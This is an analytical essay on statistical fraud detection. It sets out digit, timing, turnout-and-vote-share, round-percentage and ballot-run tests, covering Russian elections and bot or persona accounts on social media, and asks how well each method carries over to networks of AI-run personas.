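The trials on accounts have used first digits. The earliest, *Benford's Law Applies To Online Social Networks* (Golbeck, 2015), used friend and follower counts from Facebook, Twitter, Google Plus, Pinterest and LiveJournal, with samples ranging from 18,298 Facebook users to 39.6 million Pinterest users. It measured fit by the correlation between the observed and predicted shares of each first digit, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in line with each other. The correlation was above 0.99 on all five networks.

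Golbeck avoided the chi-square test because it is oversensitive in large samples, but correlation can be too insensitive. If half the accounts in a sample followed Benford's law perfectly and the other half had first digits that were all equally common, the correlation would still be exactly 1. A chi-square test on 1,000 such accounts would give a statistic of about 100, far above the threshold of 15.5. The high correlations show that the distribution of first digits has roughly the right shape, but they would not reveal a large group of unusual accounts.

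One set of numbers, the counts of accounts that Pinterest users followed, didn't fit at all because far too many began with 5. This happened because the registration page required every new user to choose at least five interests to follow. An analyst who didn't know this rule might have concluded that many Pinterest accounts were bots.

Golbeck then tested individual Twitter accounts. A digit test needs many numbers and an account has only one follower count, so she looked at the accounts it followed and recorded how many others each of them followed. She did this for 20,988 accounts that followed at least 100 others. The correlation with Benford's law was below 0.5 for 170 of them. When she examined these 170, only two seemed to belong to legitimate users, and most of the others were part of a network of Russian bots that posted random snippets of literature. The share of bots that the test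 missed is unknown because she did not report how many of the remaining 20,818 accounts were bots.

In a follow-up, *Benford's Law can detect malicious social bots* (2019), Golbeck studied a larger Russian botnet, retweets bought on Twitter and likes bought on Facebook. In all three, the bots' social connections violated Benford's Law, while those of legitimate users followed it closely. Of the botnet's roughly 13,609 accounts, 99.6% failed to conform. But Golbeck found this botnet by investigating the Russian bots from her first study, which were discovered because their digits were odd. This partly explains the high rate, so it is a poor guide to how many unknown bots the test would catch.

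Circularity is a bigger problem for the machine-learning classifiers that researchers have since trained on the nine first-digit frequencies. The best result, in 2022, was 99.98% accuracy. But the researchers had labeled 21,135 of the accounts as bots or not by checking whether their digits followed Benford's law. A classifier given those same digits can score almost perfectly by learning the labeling rule, whether or not the rule identifies bots.

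Madahali and Hall (2020), in *Application of the Benford's law to Social bots and Information Operations activities*, used datasets in which other researchers had already labelled the accounts. They ran up to three statistical tests, including chi-square, on each kind of count. When the tests disagreed, they relied on majority vote and on looking at the charts. In two datasets, genuine accounts conformed to Benford's law and bots generally did not. In a third, bots and humans behaved much alike, and the number of tweets per account fitted the law for the bots but not for the humans. Madahali and Hall suspect that this was due to how the original researchers had gathered the data.

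According to the paper's full text, its main finding about bots is that their behaviour did not follow Benford's law. This is easy to get wrong because two versions of the abstract are in circulation, and one listing contains the opposite claim.

Madahali and Hall also examined seven sets of accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-backed information operations, including 3,608 from Russia's Internet Research Agency. These sets come closest to the networks of political personas that concern analysts now. Follower counts departed from Benford's law in all seven sets, but the number of accounts followed fitted it in three and the number of likes in six. One set contained only 15 accounts, so few that the law predicts less than one count beginning with 9. The follower counts look more promising, but Madahali and Hall did not compare them with those of ordinary users who discussed the same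 subjects, so the departures could have an innocent cause, such as the accounts' similar ages.

*Social Networks Bot Detection Using Benford's Law* (Kalameyets, Levshun and colleagues, 2020) showed the difference between software and people most clearly. It compared several classes of bots with real users from different online communities, and found that digit tests could possibly identify automatically controlled bots, but not bots that people operated by hand. In slides presenting the work, the researchers added that the method cannot identify individual bots, because it analyses the distribution of digits across a whole group. They suggested applying it to each account's list of friends, as Golbeck had done, in case bots befriend other bots.

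### Minutes and seconds

Timestamps are the closest online equivalent of the last digits in a vote count. Someone who posts at 20:14:37 may have chosen the evening, but almost certainly did not choose the 37 seconds. Over many posts, each second of the minute and each minute of the hour should appear about equally often, with small exceptions. A program that posts on a schedule produces peaks at particular minutes or seconds.

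Suppose an account has posted 120 times, so about two posts should fall in each minute of the hour. If 12 fell at five minutes past the hour, chance would be a very poor explanation, because fewer than one honest account in 10,000 would have a peak that high in any of the 60 minutes. An extremely even spread would also be suspicious. For example, a program that posts every 61 minutes lands on each minute of the hour in turn, which spreads its posts much more evenly than chance would.

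This approach has worked on real accounts. An analysis of Twitter in about 2011, using only public timestamps, classed 16% of active accounts as highly automated. Among accounts that seemed to post only through a web browser, 11% were automated and disguised the source of their posts. Unlike the trials with follower counts, this method directly measures something a program controls, the timing of its posts.

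Verkamp and Gupta (2013), in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, studied five cases in which spammers flooded political conversations on Twitter, and observed that the spammers were learning to imitate human activity closely. In the Russian and Mexican cases, the spam rose and fell over the day with ordinary traffic, so a test of daily rhythm would have missed it. But according to a summary of the paper, the spam peaked at five minutes past the hour in the Russian case and fifteen minutes past in the Mexican one, as if a scheduler had started it.

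Accounts in such attacks may post too little to test one by one. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (Thomas, Grier and Paxson, 2012) describes an attack in which 25,860 fraudulent accounts sent 440,793 tweets, or about 17 each. Roughly one in seven honest accounts with that many posts will have at least three in the same minute of the hour by chance. Pooling the posts from all the accounts solves this. If the times were random, each minute of the hour would contain about 7,350 tweets, give or take 85, so an excess of only 5% in one minute would stand out.

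Pooling also makes the test more sensitive to ordinary schedules. Television debates often start on the hour, many news organisations schedule their posts, and thousands of real people may react to either within a minute or two. An analyst should therefore compare the pooled times with those of a matched group of accounts from the same conversation.

### Why the tests transfer badly to AI personas

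No published study seems to have tried a digit test or a minute-and-second test on accounts known to run on language models. The evidence comes from older bots and from people posting under false names, so any claim about AI personas relies on analogy.

The analogy is weak for last digits because nobody invents a persona's follower count. The platform counts the followers, just as honest officials count the contents of a stuffed ballot box. Even if every follower is fake, the count is correct, so its last digit is ordinary and shows none of the human habits that exposed the Nigerian return sheets.

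First-digit tests can still detect accounts with unusually similar counts, but they don't show that the counts were invented. Suppose an operator opens 200 personas on the same day and each gains between 100 and 199 followers. Every count begins with 1, so a first-digit test would flag the group. It would also flag 200 students who joined at the start of term and have similar numbers of friends. The last digits would look normal in both groups. An analyst could see the similarity more directly by looking at the counts themselves.

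The same reasoning explains many of the results on older bots. Golbeck's Russian bots followed one another, so the accounts on each bot's list had much in common. People who run false accounts by hand make more varied connections, which may be why Kalameyets and colleagues could not detect those accounts. A persona that holds conversations and attracts real followers will probably resemble the hand-run accounts more than the old botnets, and its counts will come from the same social network as everyone else's. If the operator buys followers in bulk to make new personas look established, the first digits may still reveal the purchase, as they did with the likes and retweets in Golbeck's follow-up.

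Even then, false positives would be a problem. In a research sample of 151 Facebook users, Golbeck found a correlation of only 0.761 with Benford's law. She thought this might mean that the people in the sample differed from the wider population, and did not suggest that their accounts were fake.

Timing tests are more likely to work, because even when a language model writes the text, a separate program may decide when to post it. If that program follows a timetable, the posts will cluster at certain times however varied their wording is. The test is less effective for personas that mainly reply to other people, since their timing depends on when those people post. A peak at five past the hour is therefore a useful lead, but the lack of one is poor evidence that a person is posting.

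Last digits would be more relevant if a persona network published invented numbers, such as results from a poll that never took place. A person or a language model would have made up those figures, as the Nigerian officials apparently did. However, the experiments on invented digits tested people, and a language model may not have the same habits.

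## Turnout and vote-share tests

Digit tests examine each count by itself. Most published estimates of fraud in Russian elections come from tests of how turnout and the leading party's vote share vary together across thousands of precincts. An analyst can calculate rough equivalents of both figures for a social media platform, but they are harder to interpret, mainly because every persona adds to the population that the analyst measures.

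In a hypothetical precinct with 1,000 registered voters, 400 people vote and 160 of them choose the leading party. Turnout and the party's vote share are both 40%. If officials stuff 200 ballots for the party, it has 360 votes out of 600, and both figures rise to 60%. If officials instead switch 80 votes to the party, it has 240 votes out of 400, so its share rises to 60% but turnout stays at 40%. A test for turnout and vote share rising together can detect the stuffing but not the switching.

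### The election fingerprint

An election fingerprint is a two-dimensional histogram of precincts, with turnout on one axis and the winner's vote share on the other. The analyst divides both axes into small steps, such as one percentage point, and colours each square by the number of precincts in it. In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (2012), Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues drew fingerprints for twelve elections in eleven countries. They left out places with fewer than 100 registered voters, where a few people can produce extreme percentages.

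In most of these countries, the precincts clustered around one typical turnout and vote share. Ballot stuffing raises both, which moves a precinct up and to the right. With 100 stuffed ballots, the invented precinct would have 50% turnout and a 52% share, and with 200, both would be 60%. Because officials stuff different amounts in different places, the affected precincts form a long tail. Vote switching raises only the share, which moves a precinct straight up. This makes the cluster taller, but so do real differences in the party's popularity.

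The fingerprints for Russia and Uganda had tails like this and a second cluster where turnout and the leading party's share were both close to 100%. Stuffing alone could not have produced the second cluster. If officials in the invented precinct cast all 600 absent voters' ballots for the leading party, turnout would reach 100%, but the party's share would be only 76%. To report a share near 100%, they would have to remove the opposition's votes as well, or make up the whole result.

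### Two fraud parameters

To put numbers on these patterns, Klimek and colleagues simulated elections with different amounts of fraud and looked for the simulation closest to the real result. They treated each precinct as follows:

1. They kept its real number of registered voters and drew an honest turnout and vote share at random from two bell curves. They centred the curves on the peaks of the real data and took the widths from precincts below the peaks, which fraud in the winner's favour should have affected least.
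2. With probability $f_i$, they added "incremental fraud", which gives the winner some of the absent voters' ballots and some of the opposition's votes.
3. With probability $f_e$, they added "extreme fraud", which gives the winner nearly all of both.

In a precinct with incremental fraud, the winner's votes are

$$W = N\left[av + x(1-a) + x^{\alpha}(1-v)a\right]$$

where N is the number of registered voters, a is the honest turnout, v is the honest vote share and x is the proportion of absent voters whose ballots officials stuff. The three terms are the honest votes, the stuffed ballots and the switched votes. The exponent α sets the balance between stuffing and switching. In the invented precinct, stuffing 200 of the 600 missing ballots means that x is one third. With α at 2.3, the best fit for Russia in 2011, officials would also switch about 19 of the opposition's 240 votes. With α at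 0.31, the best fit for Uganda, they would switch about 171.

Klimek and colleagues tried every combination of $f_i$ and $f_e$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, kept the one that best reproduced the distribution of the winner's votes, and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. For Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, $f_i$ was 0.64 and $f_e$ was 0.033. For its presidential election three months later, they were 0.39 and 0.021. The values were 0.49 and 0.011 for Uganda, and both were zero for Switzerland. An $f_i$ of 0.64 means that the model fits best when 64% of precincts have some incremental fraud. The simulated fraud in many of those precincts is small, so 0.64 is not the share of votes that were false.

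Real countries do not always fit the model's simple description of honest voting. Canada's fingerprint had two clusters because the winning Conservatives received 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and more than 40% in most other provinces. Finland's cluster spread in two directions after the True Finns, a populist party, mobilised voters in most of the country but not around Helsinki. The fraud parameters for both countries were still near zero. Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences could affect $f_i$, but rule them out as an explanation for signs of extreme fraud. That seems right for thousands of precincts with 100% turnout, although a few honest precincts, such as hospitals and military bases, report nearly complete turnout.

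The estimates also depend heavily on how the analyst fits the model. In work that led towards a later model called eforensics, Kalinin and Mebane tried to refine this one and put fraud in Russia's 2011 election below 1.4%, less than a tenth of other estimates. *Elections and statistics* (2012), a Russian-language survey, argues that they probably made a mathematical mistake in the fitting.

### Shpilkin's estimate of anomalous votes

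Sergey Shpilkin's method estimates a number of votes rather than a number of precincts. The physicist began analysing Russian results in 2007. He built on the work of the American diplomat John Brady Kiesling, who first studied how candidates' votes varied with turnout, according to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026). The method assumes that, without ballot stuffing, the ratio of the leader's votes to everyone else's would be about the same at every level of turnout.

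Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2012), in *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis*, set out the calculation. They grouped precincts by turnout, in steps of half a percentage point, and added up the leader's votes, f(t), and all other votes, g(t), in each group. At low turnout the two totals were proportional, so that f = αg. (This α has nothing to do with the exponent in the previous model.) Above a threshold turnout t₀, the leader had more votes than this ratio predicts, and the excess is the estimate:

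$$A = \sum_{t > t_0} \left[f(t) - \alpha\, g(t)\right]$$

A simple test case has ten honest copies of the invented precinct and five stuffed ones. In the honest precincts, the leader has 160 votes for every 240 that go to others, so α is two thirds. The five stuffed precincts contain 1,800 votes for the leader and 1,200 for others. At the honest ratio, the leader would have only 800 votes there, so the excess is 1,000, which is exactly the number of stuffed ballots.

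Vote switching makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose officials also switch 80 votes in each of five more precincts. Those precincts still have 40% turnout, so they enter the baseline and raise α from 0.67 to 0.875. The estimate for the stuffed precincts falls to 750, although there are now 1,400 false votes. The estimate can also be too high. If officials stuff 200 ballots and switch 80 votes in the same precinct, the party gains 280 false votes. The original baseline of two thirds gives an estimate of 333, because the switched votes are also missing from the other parties' total.

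In the real elections, Kobak and colleagues calculated the excess separately for the urban and rural parts of each region. For most regions, they set the threshold so that a fifth of all ballots came from precincts at or below it. In 2011, they found about 11 million anomalous votes among United Russia's 32.4 million. Removing them would have lowered the party's result from 49% to about 39%. In 2012, they found about 7 million among Vladimir Putin's 45.6 million.

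They described the 2011 figure as probably an upper estimate, because some of the link between turnout and support could have been natural. Shukshin (2024) found 22 million anomalous paper votes for Putin in that year's presidential election and called this a lower-bound estimate, because the method leaves out other kinds of fraud. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a natural link between turnout and support inflates the estimate and vote switching in low-turnout precincts reduces it.

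The method also doesn't work in a region with hardly any honest precincts, because they establish the ratio that the rest are compared with. *Elections and statistics* concludes that the method can distinguish fraud of about 10% from fraud of about 1%, but that precise figures are doubtful. It also questions whether an analyst should try to restore the "true" result of a rigged vote, and compares this to subtracting the overstep from a long jumper's distance instead of disqualifying the jump.

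### Honest reasons for high turnout and high support

Turnout and support for the leading party can rise together without fraud. In Russia, small settlements tend to have higher turnout and to give United Russia more votes, so combining villages and cities produces some of this pattern. Kobak and colleagues therefore looked within individual constituencies, which are groups of neighbouring polling stations. In 2011, turnout and United Russia's share rose together significantly in 46% of constituencies and moved in opposite directions in only 3%. Separating small rural precincts from larger ones lowered the national estimate only from 11 million to 10.5 million.

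Moscow provides better evidence because its population barely changed between the two elections. In December 2011, United Russia did much better in the city's high-turnout precincts. Mass protests over fraud followed, and in March 2012 most of the country's polling stations had cameras and there were many more volunteer observers. Putin's share in Moscow was then lower where turnout was higher. The typical spread in results between stations in the same constituency also fell from 12 percentage points to 4. Voting for a person rather than a party could explain part of the change, but it is hard to see why that would reverse the relationship between turnout and vote share.

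About 5.5% of polling stations had machines that scanned and counted the ballots. In 2011, United Russia's vote share at these stations averaged 7.1 percentage points lower than at hand-counted stations in the same constituencies. Officials did not place the machines at random, so some of the gap may reflect where the machines were.

*Elections and statistics* describes a 2018 check in which Polish observers watched video from 11 randomly chosen polling stations and counted the people who approached the ballot boxes. At three stations in the republic of Kabardino-Balkaria, they counted turnout of 21 to 34%, while officials reported 76 to 86%. Three stations in Tatarstan and the Penza region also had inflated figures, but five others there matched the observers' counts exactly. The sample is small, but the check is closer to an audit than to an anomaly test because it required no assumptions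 about how turnout and support should be related.

An analyst who has only the published returns can still allow for geography by comparing each precinct with its neighbours. Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues (2017), in *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017*, did this for 166,679 polling stations. They calculated how far each station's "Yes" share lay from the average in its district,

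$$Z_v(i) = \frac{v_i - \mu_{\text{district}}}{\sigma_{\text{district}}}$$

and did the same for turnout. Here μ is the average share at the district's other stations and σ is their standard deviation. A precinct in a strongly pro-government district then stands out only if it is unusual for that district. They used these figures to compare small stations with large ones, on the theory that voters are easier to intimidate where few people are watching. In small Turkish stations, turnout and the "Yes" share were both further above the district average than in 21 reference elections from ten countries.

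The ordinary fingerprint, which does not allow for geography, gave an $f_i$ of 0.058, with a margin of 0.019, suggesting stuffing in about 6% of stations. Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues concluded that the irregularities were just large enough to change the outcome, which was 51.4% "Yes". This conclusion is less secure because they based it on adding up the votes from the largest station to the smallest and observing that "Yes" passed 50% only near the end. The same would happen in an honest referendum if small villages favoured "Yes".

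### Peaks at round percentages

The third test looks for precincts whose results are suspiciously close to whole percentages. Officials who want to please their superiors may pick an attractive figure, such as 75% turnout, and then calculate how many ballots to report. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, tested this idea on seven Russian elections from 2000 to 2012.

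One test counts the precincts where turnout or the leader's share is within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. For example, a precinct with 974 registered voters cannot have exactly 70% turnout, but 682 voters make 70.02%, which is close enough to count. Each figure has about a 1 in 10 chance of falling in this range, so roughly 19% of precincts without fraud should qualify on at least one.

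The exact proportion depends on precinct size, so Kobak and colleagues used simulations as their null model. They gave each registered voter a probability of voting equal to the precinct's real turnout, and each ballot a probability of favouring the leader equal to the leader's real share, then simulated the election 10,000 times. In a precinct with 1,000 voters and 60% turnout, chance alone moves turnout by about 1.5 points in either direction. This is more than enough to smooth out an artificial peak at exactly 60%, but it hardly changes the overall distribution.

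In the Russian elections of 2000 and 2003, the number of precincts with whole-percentage results was within the simulated range. From 2004 onwards, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was about 1,000 precincts in most years and nearly 2,000 in 2008. Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland had no such excess, and neither did Russian results near half percentages, such as 70.5%. The Russian peaks at whole percentages appeared mainly above 70% and were highest at multiples of five.

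Officials rounding their counts could not easily have caused these peaks. Russian precinct protocols record ballot counts, not percentages, and a round percentage usually requires counts that are not round. When Kobak and colleagues removed the precincts with counts ending in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. Most of the excess came from 15 regions. Without them, the cluster near 100% in the fingerprint disappeared, and the link between turnout and the leader's share became much weaker. The agreement between the two tests is reassuring because they detect different traces, and honest differences between town and country would not produce sharp peaks at whole percentages.

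This test can also detect some vote switching. An official who switches votes until the leading party has exactly 75% leaves turnout unchanged but produces a whole-number share. However, the test cannot measure total fraud, because many precincts with fraud report percentages that are not round. The peaks sometimes indicate which figures officials were aiming for. In 2024, Shukshin found peaks at nearly every whole percentage of Putin's share above 85% and of turnout above 70%, and concluded that 85% and 70% had been the targets.

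### Russia's parliamentary election of September 2026

The most recent major use of these methods followed Russia's parliamentary election of 18–20 September 2026. Officially, United Russia won 58% of the party-list vote with 59% turnout. Ella Pamfilova, head of the Central Election Commission, said officials had recorded two cases of ballot stuffing in more than 90,000 polling stations, according to The Moscow Times' *Глава ЦИК после «победы» «Единой России» заявила, что вбросы на выборах были* (2026).

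Meduza compared charts of individual precincts for 2021 and 2026. In 2021, most precincts were in a core with turnout of 35 to 40% and about 30% support for United Russia, and a tail of other precincts stretched towards higher values of both. In 2026, the core was in nearly the same place, with support of about 35%, but it was much smaller, and the tail had become so dense that it formed several clusters. In the 2024 presidential election, the core had disappeared.

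Two news outlets used Shpilkin's method to estimate United Russia's real support. Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta Europe* (2026) reports that the exiled newspaper of that name put it at 34%, the centre of the core. Khairutdinov put it at no more than 35%, using precincts with turnout of 20 to 29% as the honest baseline. He classed 18.4 million of the party's 30 million paper votes as anomalous. Meduza's *Actual turnout in Russia's State Duma election was about 40%, experts say* (2026) reports that the mathematician Boris Ovchinnikov and the election observer Roman Udot estimated real turnout at about 40%. This roughly fits Khairutdinov's figure, because removing 18.4 million votes would lower turnout among Russia's roughly 110 million registered voters from 59% to about 42%. But all these estimates rely on the same official returns and similar reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than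 it looks.

Khairutdinov's total of 18.4 million anomalous votes is fairly sensitive to the baseline. His figures imply about 21.5 million paper votes for the other parties. With that number fixed, raising United Russia's assumed honest share from 35% to 40% lowers the total to about 15.7 million, a drop of roughly half a million votes for each percentage point.

United Russia's honest vote share in 2011 may have been higher than the main cluster of precincts suggests. That cluster was at about 30% support, but the region-by-region calculation gave the party about 39%. Some regions really do have both higher turnout and more government supporters, and a national baseline counts their extra votes as anomalous. But the regional calculation treats fraud as normal in regions where nearly every precinct has fraudulent results, so it can overstate the honest share.

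A different baseline could not easily explain the lowest estimates. Shukshin reported a range of 9 million to 18 million false votes. With Khairutdinov's data, a total of 9 million would require an honest share of about 49%, far above the core. The range must therefore reflect larger differences in data and method, as Shukshin suggested. He did not use Shpilkin's method for 2026 because it detects stuffing, and none of the 73 altered Moscow results he examined involved stuffing.

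Leonid Volkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, an opposition group, made a related criticism. He argued that Shpilkin's method works when the data has a clear core of honest precincts and relatively few dishonest ones. In 2026, most precincts were in the tail. The core was still visible, so the method could produce an estimate, but it used a minority of precincts to represent the whole country.

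Estimates for earlier elections give an idea of the trend. Shpilkin (2016) calculated a total for 2016 in *Statistical estimates of vote counting fraud during Russian State Duma elections*, and the Free Russia Foundation (2026) cites his figure for 2021.

| Election | Anomalous votes for the winner | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, parliamentary | about 11 million | Kobak and colleagues |
| 2012, presidential | about 7 million | Kobak and colleagues |
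| 2016, parliamentary | 12.6 million | Shpilkin |
| 2021, parliamentary | 13.8 million | Shpilkin |
| 2024, presidential | 22 million, paper votes only | Shukshin |
| 2026, parliamentary | 18.4 million, paper votes outside Moscow | Khairutdinov |

The analysts chose baselines differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. The two latest figures are the highest even though they leave out many electronic votes.

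### The same numbers on a platform

An analyst could draw a fingerprint for a platform using the substitutes described earlier. Communities would replace precincts, and participation (the share of active accounts that post about an issue) would replace turnout.

A community with the same numbers as the invented precinct would have 1,000 active accounts, of which 400 post about an issue and 160 support one side. If an operator adds 200 personas that all post in favour of that side, the number of accounts posting rises to 600, as the number of ballots did. But the personas also count as active accounts, so the total rises to 1,200 and participation rises only to 50%.

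| | Taking part | Participation or turnout | Share for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest precinct or community | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Precinct with 200 stuffed ballots | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Community with 200 added personas | 600 of 1,200 | 50% | 60% |
| Community where 200 real supporters start posting | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

In general, if a community has N active accounts and honest participation p, adding k personas that all post about the issue raises participation by

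$$\frac{k(1-p)}{N+k}$$

while stuffing k ballots raises turnout by k/N. The difference is greatest in communities where most people already take part. If participation is 80%, the same 200 personas raise it only to 83%.

The operator therefore influences both the numerator and the denominator of the participation rate. Personas that post about other subjects enlarge the denominator without adding to the debate, which lowers the rate. Election officials can sometimes do something similar by changing the voter roll, which *Elections and statistics* lists among the ways to alter turnout that Shpilkin's method does not allow for. However, outsiders can check a voter roll, while a platform has no equivalent for them to check.

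The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. When 200 real people who had been silent start to defend their side, perhaps because of a scandal, the community looks exactly like the stuffed precinct. It is also further from the honest starting point than the community with 200 personas, so a test that ranked communities by this pattern would rate the one with genuine supporters as more suspicious.

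An analyst could hold the denominator of the participation rate constant by counting only accounts that were active before the argument began. New personas would then raise participation from 40% to 60%, as stuffed ballots raise turnout. But honest newcomers would also raise it, and personas the operator created earlier would already be in the denominator.

Shpilkin's calculation also depends on knowing the normal ratio between the two sides. Given that ratio, the excess in the infiltrated community is 200 accounts, whatever the denominator. But people choose online communities partly for their politics, so a hunting group and an animal-rights group have no common ratio. Before estimating any excess, the analyst should check whether the two sides' numbers are proportional across communities with low participation, because the method has no baseline if they aren't.

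Round percentages are even less likely to help. No official reports a community's participation rate, so nobody has a target to meet. The test might work if an operator's software followed strict quotas, such as making exactly 30% of every persona's posts political. Many accounts would then have nearly the same proportion of political posts, creating a peak at that percentage. This is speculative, and software that chose topics at random would not produce such a peak.

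### The nearest trial on accounts

*Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates, 2022) is the closest study to a turnout and vote-share test. It examined 2.3 million tweets from 251,000 accounts before Chile's constitutional referendum in October 2020, comparing the two sides but not calculating participation by community. The researchers identified some users' positions from hashtags in their profile names, then trained a classifier to infer everyone else's from their words, links and interactions.

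The classifier labelled 81.2% of accounts as in favour of a new constitution and 17.3% as against, with the rest unclear. In the referendum, 78.3% voted in favour and 21.7% against. The close match is encouraging for using accounts as a substitute for vote share, but one referendum with a lopsided result does not establish that accounts usually split the way voters do.

The "against" side published more content than its share of accounts would suggest. The study's results did not support the explanation that a few operators were inflating its presence. Accounts counted as bots if they were among the 7.5% with the most unusual behaviour, had registered after the study period began, and had more than four digits in their usernames. Only 0.66% of accounts met all three conditions, and they did not post suspiciously large amounts. The extra content could have come from committed opponents who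 posted often.

The researchers found stronger signs of coordination in who retweeted whom. Bots were unusually common in some communities on both sides, and those communities were larger on the "against" side. However, each of the 118 communities contained at least one supposed bot, which the researchers took as a sign that their criteria produced false positives.

The 251,000 accounts were estimated to be about 10% of Chile's Twitter users. This is a kind of participation rate, but it gives only one data point, and a fingerprint needs hundreds. Analysts should treat the fingerprint as untested on social media accounts, product reviews and public comments. Petitions may be a better place to start if the website publishes signatures by district, because analysts can then calculate turnout from census populations, which the operator of the fake accounts cannot enlarge. But a petition records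 only supporters, so analysts would have turnout but no vote share.

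## Tests for batches: runs of ballots and bursts of new accounts

A test for batches can work inside a single polling station, whereas the tests on turnout and vote share need hundreds of precincts because they compare precincts with one another. Someone who stuffs a ballot box usually adds a stack of ballots marked the same way. Unless officials shuffle the ballots thoroughly, the stack appears in the count as an improbably long run of identical votes. Operators of fake accounts often acquire them in batches too, so the creation dates can cluster. Researchers have compared the ballot test with physical evidence in one Russian town and tried an account version on Twitter data from the 2020 US election.

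### Runs of identical votes in Vlasikha

Vlasikha, a closed town near Moscow that houses the headquarters of Russia's nuclear missile force, elected a town council on 6–8 September 2024. Each voter could choose up to five of 11 candidates, on paper at one of nine polling stations or online. After the first and second days, officials sealed the paper ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe overnight. After the third day they emptied the bags, stacked all the ballots and read them aloud one at a time, while observers recorded the votes in order.

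Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, analysed these transcripts. Their null model treats each ballot as independent of the one before it. The probability p that a ballot names a particular candidate is that candidate's share of the ballots at the station, and q is 1 − p. In a count of n ballots, the probability of at least one run of s or more votes for the candidate is then

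$$\alpha \le \left[1 + q(n-s)\right]p^s$$

A run that starts with the first ballot has probability $p^s$. A run can also start at any of n − s later positions, but a ballot that doesn't name the candidate must come just before it, so each of these runs has probability $qp^s$. The formula adds these probabilities. It slightly overstates the answer because it counts a transcript with two long runs twice.

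Suppose a candidate's name is on half of 100 ballots. The formula gives a probability of about 4.5% for a run of ten and about 1 in 26,000 for a run of 20. If the name is on 90 of the 100 ballots, about three in four honest counts contain a run of 20. Whether a long run is suspicious therefore depends on the candidate's popularity.

At polling station 220, 170 of the 346 valid ballots were for Zelenchenko, a United Russia candidate, and 77 of those 170 came one after another. The probability of a run that long occurring by chance is about 2 in 10²².

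Officials can break up a stack by mixing the ballots, so Podlazov and Makarov added a second test, which counts all the runs in the transcript. Partial mixing leaves fragments of the stack intact, and the sequence still switches too rarely between votes for the candidate and votes without. The expected number of runs is

$$\mu = 1 + 2pq(n-1)$$

For Zelenchenko this gives about 173 runs, with a standard deviation of about 9. The transcript had 68.

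Podlazov and Makarov tested every candidate, and looked for long stretches without votes as well as with them. Chance therefore had up to 22 opportunities per station to produce a small probability, and they corrected for this by multiplying the smallest one by roughly the number of attempts. The corrected results are in the last two columns of this table:

| Station | Bags with physical signs of tampering | Officials mixed ballots deliberately | Longest run | Number of runs |
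|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | both | yes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 213 | second day | no record | 1 in 200 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 214 | second day | no | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| 215 | none | no | 1 in 6 | 1 in 160 |
| 216 | both | yes | 1 in 4,000 | under 1 in a billion |
| 217 | both | yes | 2 in 5 | 1 in 400 |
| 218 | both | no | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
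| 219 | first day | no | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| 220 | inconclusive | no | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |

### How the physical evidence compares

The physical evidence comes from photographs and videos of the security bags. At seven stations, the sealing tape on a bag looked different when officials opened it than when they sealed it. The tape was usually narrower, as if someone had replaced the original with tape cut from a second bag with the same number. At station 219, someone had swapped the entire bag for a duplicate and forged the signatures on it. Podlazov and Makarov count at least 11 bags with signs of tampering, containing 1,479 ballots.

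The photographs from station 220 were too poor to settle the matter. But exactly 129 ballots there named the same five pro-administration candidates, and the first day's bag had held 129 ballots. At station 219 officials did not mix the ballots at all, so the researchers could trace a stretch of the transcript to the swapped bag. That stretch included a few stray votes, perhaps as a disguise, but none for Razina, a popular Communist candidate who went 130 ballots in a row without a vote.

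With a probability limit of 1 in a billion, the tests flag five of the nine stations. A limit of 1 in 1,000, which Russian courts accept in paternity cases, adds stations 212 and 213 but still misses 217, where officials had mixed the ballots well. Podlazov and Makarov then changed what they counted as a vote, from a ballot naming one candidate to a ballot naming all five leading candidates. This gave station 217 a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁵, but station 215 still looked ordinary. The new definition also no longer flagged station 212, so they devised a third to flag it.

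Changing a test after seeing the results makes a small probability less convincing. A few extra attempts cannot explain a result as extreme as the one at station 217. The third definition gave station 212 a less extreme probability, about 1 in 16,000, which adds little to the original result.

The bigger weakness is that only one station appears to have been honest, which is far too few to establish a false positive rate. Even this station had fewer runs than the null model predicts. Podlazov and Makarov suggest that successive ballots may not be fully independent, perhaps because people who vote together leave their ballots close together in the box. This is a reason for caution and for using the stricter limit. Another weakness is that opposition candidates and observers collected most of the evidence, and election officials destroyed the video recordings that could have confirmed it. The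 journal version of the study, *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence*, adds that Russia's Supreme Court upheld rulings against Podlazov and Makarov's case, including one that excluded the statistics and images from evidence.

This test works only where observers can watch the count and write down the order of the ballots, because ordinary election returns do not include it. Social media platforms record a similar order automatically, because every account has a creation date.

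### Bursts of new accounts

For *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* (2023), Bellutta and Carley collected 541 million tweets about the 2020 US election, written by 21 million accounts between December 2019 and February 2021. They counted how many of these accounts were created on each day of the previous ten years, then looked for days with unusually high counts.

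For this they borrowed a method from radar called constant false alarm rate detection. A radar receiver has to pick out an echo from background noise that keeps changing, so it compares each signal with its neighbours instead of using a fixed limit. Bellutta and Carley compared each day with the 27 days on either side of it, after leaving out the week centred on the day itself. If the analyst included that week, a burst lasting several days would raise its own threshold. The threshold for day d is

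$$t_d = \left(p_{fa}^{-1/54} - 1\right)\sum_{i=4}^{30}\left(h_{d-i} + h_{d+i}\right)$$

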